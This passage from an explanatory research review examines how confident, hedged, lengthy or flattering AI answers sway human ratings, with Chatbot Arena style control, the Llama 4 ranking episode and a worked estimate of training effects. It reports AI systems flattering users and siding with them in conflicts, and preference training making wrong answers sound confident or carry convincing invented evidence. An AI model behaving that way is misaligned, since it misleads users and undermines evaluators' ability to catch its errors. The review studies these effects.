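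Besides differing in tone, cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may have made their errors easier to find. Readers' general impressions of an answer may also have affected how many errors they reported. When the researchers paired an answer with the wrong question, crowdworkers reported more factual errors in it, even though a statement's truth doesn't depend on the question above it. People who dislike a cautious answer may likewise be more inclined to report errors without being better at finding them.

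In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) kept the content more constant. Each of 800 people saw an image, a moral scenario and an AI's verdict with its reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers left out a step, introduced a contradiction or invented a detail. They then changed individual words to make the tone hedged, neutral or confident, and checked that this did not noticeably change the length.

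People reported an error in 50.4% of cases with a hedged tone, 47.0% with a neutral one and 40.5% with a confident one. But tone hardly affected their agreement with the verdict or their trust in the AI, so a questionnaire about trust alone would have missed the effect.

These percentages seem to combine flawed and flawless reasoning, because their average of 46% is close to the 48% average when flawless reasoning is included and well below the 58% average for the three kinds of flawed reasoning. A confident tone may therefore have made people worse at spotting errors or less willing to report them. We would need separate rates for flawed and flawless reasoning at each tone to tell which. The experiment also concerned moral judgements, where people may disagree about whether a missing step is an error.

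### Adjusting public votes for style

Chatbot Arena's usual ranking gives each model a strength, and the difference between two models' strengths predicts how often one will beat the other. In August 2024, the site introduced "style control", which adds the style of the answers to the calculation:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (style of A − style of B)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and γ is the weight voters give to style, estimated from many votes. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, so its log-odds are 0.41. If A writes longer answers and the extra length accounts for 0.25 of that, the remaining 0.16 means A would win about 54% of votes if the answers were equally long.

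The first version of style control adjusted for length, headings, lists and bold type. Length mattered far more than the other features. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. This is evidence that style affects votes, but the adjustment does not measure overrating. Some long answers deserve to win because they are more complete, and the adjustment did not include confident or flattering language.

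The Llama 4 episode shows how much a developer's tuning can affect a model's ranking. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417, which put the model in second place. But the score came from an unreleased experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation. Its answers tended to be long, chatty and full of emojis. When Chatbot Arena tested the version that people could download, it ranked 32nd.

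Style control moved the experimental version only from second place to fifth, so length and formatting don't seem to account for most of its lead. Voters may have liked its friendly tone, or its answers may have been better. Meta did not publish enough about how the two versions differed to settle this. Without a separate measure of quality, we can't tell from the votes how much of the preference was due to better answers.

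### When the reply takes the user's side

Flattery changes the content of a reply as well as its tone, because telling someone they were right to lie to a friend is a judgement about what they did. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments on its effects with 1,604 people. Participants either read replies about imagined conflicts with other people or discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. The researchers randomly varied whether the AI took the participant's side.

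People who got the flattering replies became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those replies as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. The researchers assigned the replies at random, so these results are much stronger evidence that flattery itself wins approval than are the thumbs-up ratings in Anthropic's study of Claude conversations.

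It's harder to say how far people overrated the flattering replies. The researchers had only one side of each real conflict, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, not what happened to their relationships. Still, the ratings didn't show that the AI might be making a conflict worse. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that agreement can discourage people from examining an answer critically, so a flattered user may be less likely to notice the problem later.

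### From readers' reactions to the effect of training

Experiments that change the wording of answers show how people respond to a style, but not whether training produced it. To estimate how much training adds to overrating through confident wording, we need to know how much more common training makes that wording and how much the wording affects people's ratings.

Suppose that tuning raises the share of wrong answers with confident wording from 40% to 80%. Suppose also that people accept 50% of wrong answers with such wording and 30% of those without it. The false acceptance rate is then:

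- Before tuning: 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 30% = 38%
- After tuning: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% = 46%

The increase of 8 percentage points is the product of the two changes:

(80% − 40%) × (50% − 30%) = 8 percentage points

This is the effect on wrong answers only. If 40 out of every 100 answers are wrong, people accept 3.2 more of them. Confident wording may also become more common in the 60 right answers. If the share of right answers with confident wording rises from 60% to 90%, and that wording raises their acceptance from 80% to 90%, people accept 1.8 more right answers. The helpfulness gap widens by 5 points in total, but more than a third of that increase comes from people accepting answers they should accept.

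The 8-point estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The wording itself causes the extra acceptance, and confident wording added by researchers has the same effect as the wording that training produces.
- Tuning doesn't change the mix of errors. If it leaves subtler errors, false acceptance could rise even if the tone stayed the same.
- The answers that gain confident wording are typical. If training adds it mostly to absurd errors that nobody would accept, the effect is smaller.
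- People respond to confident wording in the same way before and after tuning. They may pay less attention to it once almost every answer sounds sure.
- Both studies define confident wording in the same way and use similar questions and people.

Breaking any one of these can change the result substantially. For example, if longer explanations made confident wording more persuasive after tuning, people might accept 60% of confidently worded errors instead of 50%. The false acceptance rate would then reach 54%, an increase of 16 points, and part of that increase would be an interaction between tone and length.

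The estimate depends just as much on which experiment is used. In the medical study by Kim and colleagues, people accepted wrong answers 8 percentage points more often when the answers lacked a first-person hedge, and 15 points more often when they lacked an impersonal one. If tuning made unhedged wording 40 points more common among wrong answers, people would accept wrong answers about 3 points more often based on the first effect, or 6 based on the second. But in *Relying on the Unreliable*, people's reliance differed by 88 points between the "not sure" and "completely sure" phrases. If tuning replaced "not sure" with "completely sure" in 40% of wrong answers, and people responded to real errors in the same way, the increase would be about 35 points.

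By comparison, Wen and colleagues found that preference training raised false acceptance by 18 to 24 percentage points in their main experiments. If the medical study is the better guide, removing hedges would explain only part of that increase. That would fit the answers they saw, in which training had also made the arguments more consistent and the invented evidence more convincing. But the two studies' tasks are too different to subtract one result from the other.

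No study seems to have compared the same model before and after tuning to measure both how much more confident its wording became and how much more often people accepted its errors as a result. Some researchers have found that tuned models report too much confidence and that reward models give higher scores to confident wording, but they didn't measure how much more often people accepted the resulting errors. Wen and colleagues measured acceptance before and after training, but didn't isolate the effect of tone.

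Hosking and colleagues came closest, finding that crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive answers. They also found that Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. But Command had also been trained on preference scores, though by a different method, and the two were built on different base models, so something other than RLHF could explain the difference in tone. The researchers call this evidence preliminary and suggest repeating the comparison with equivalent base models.
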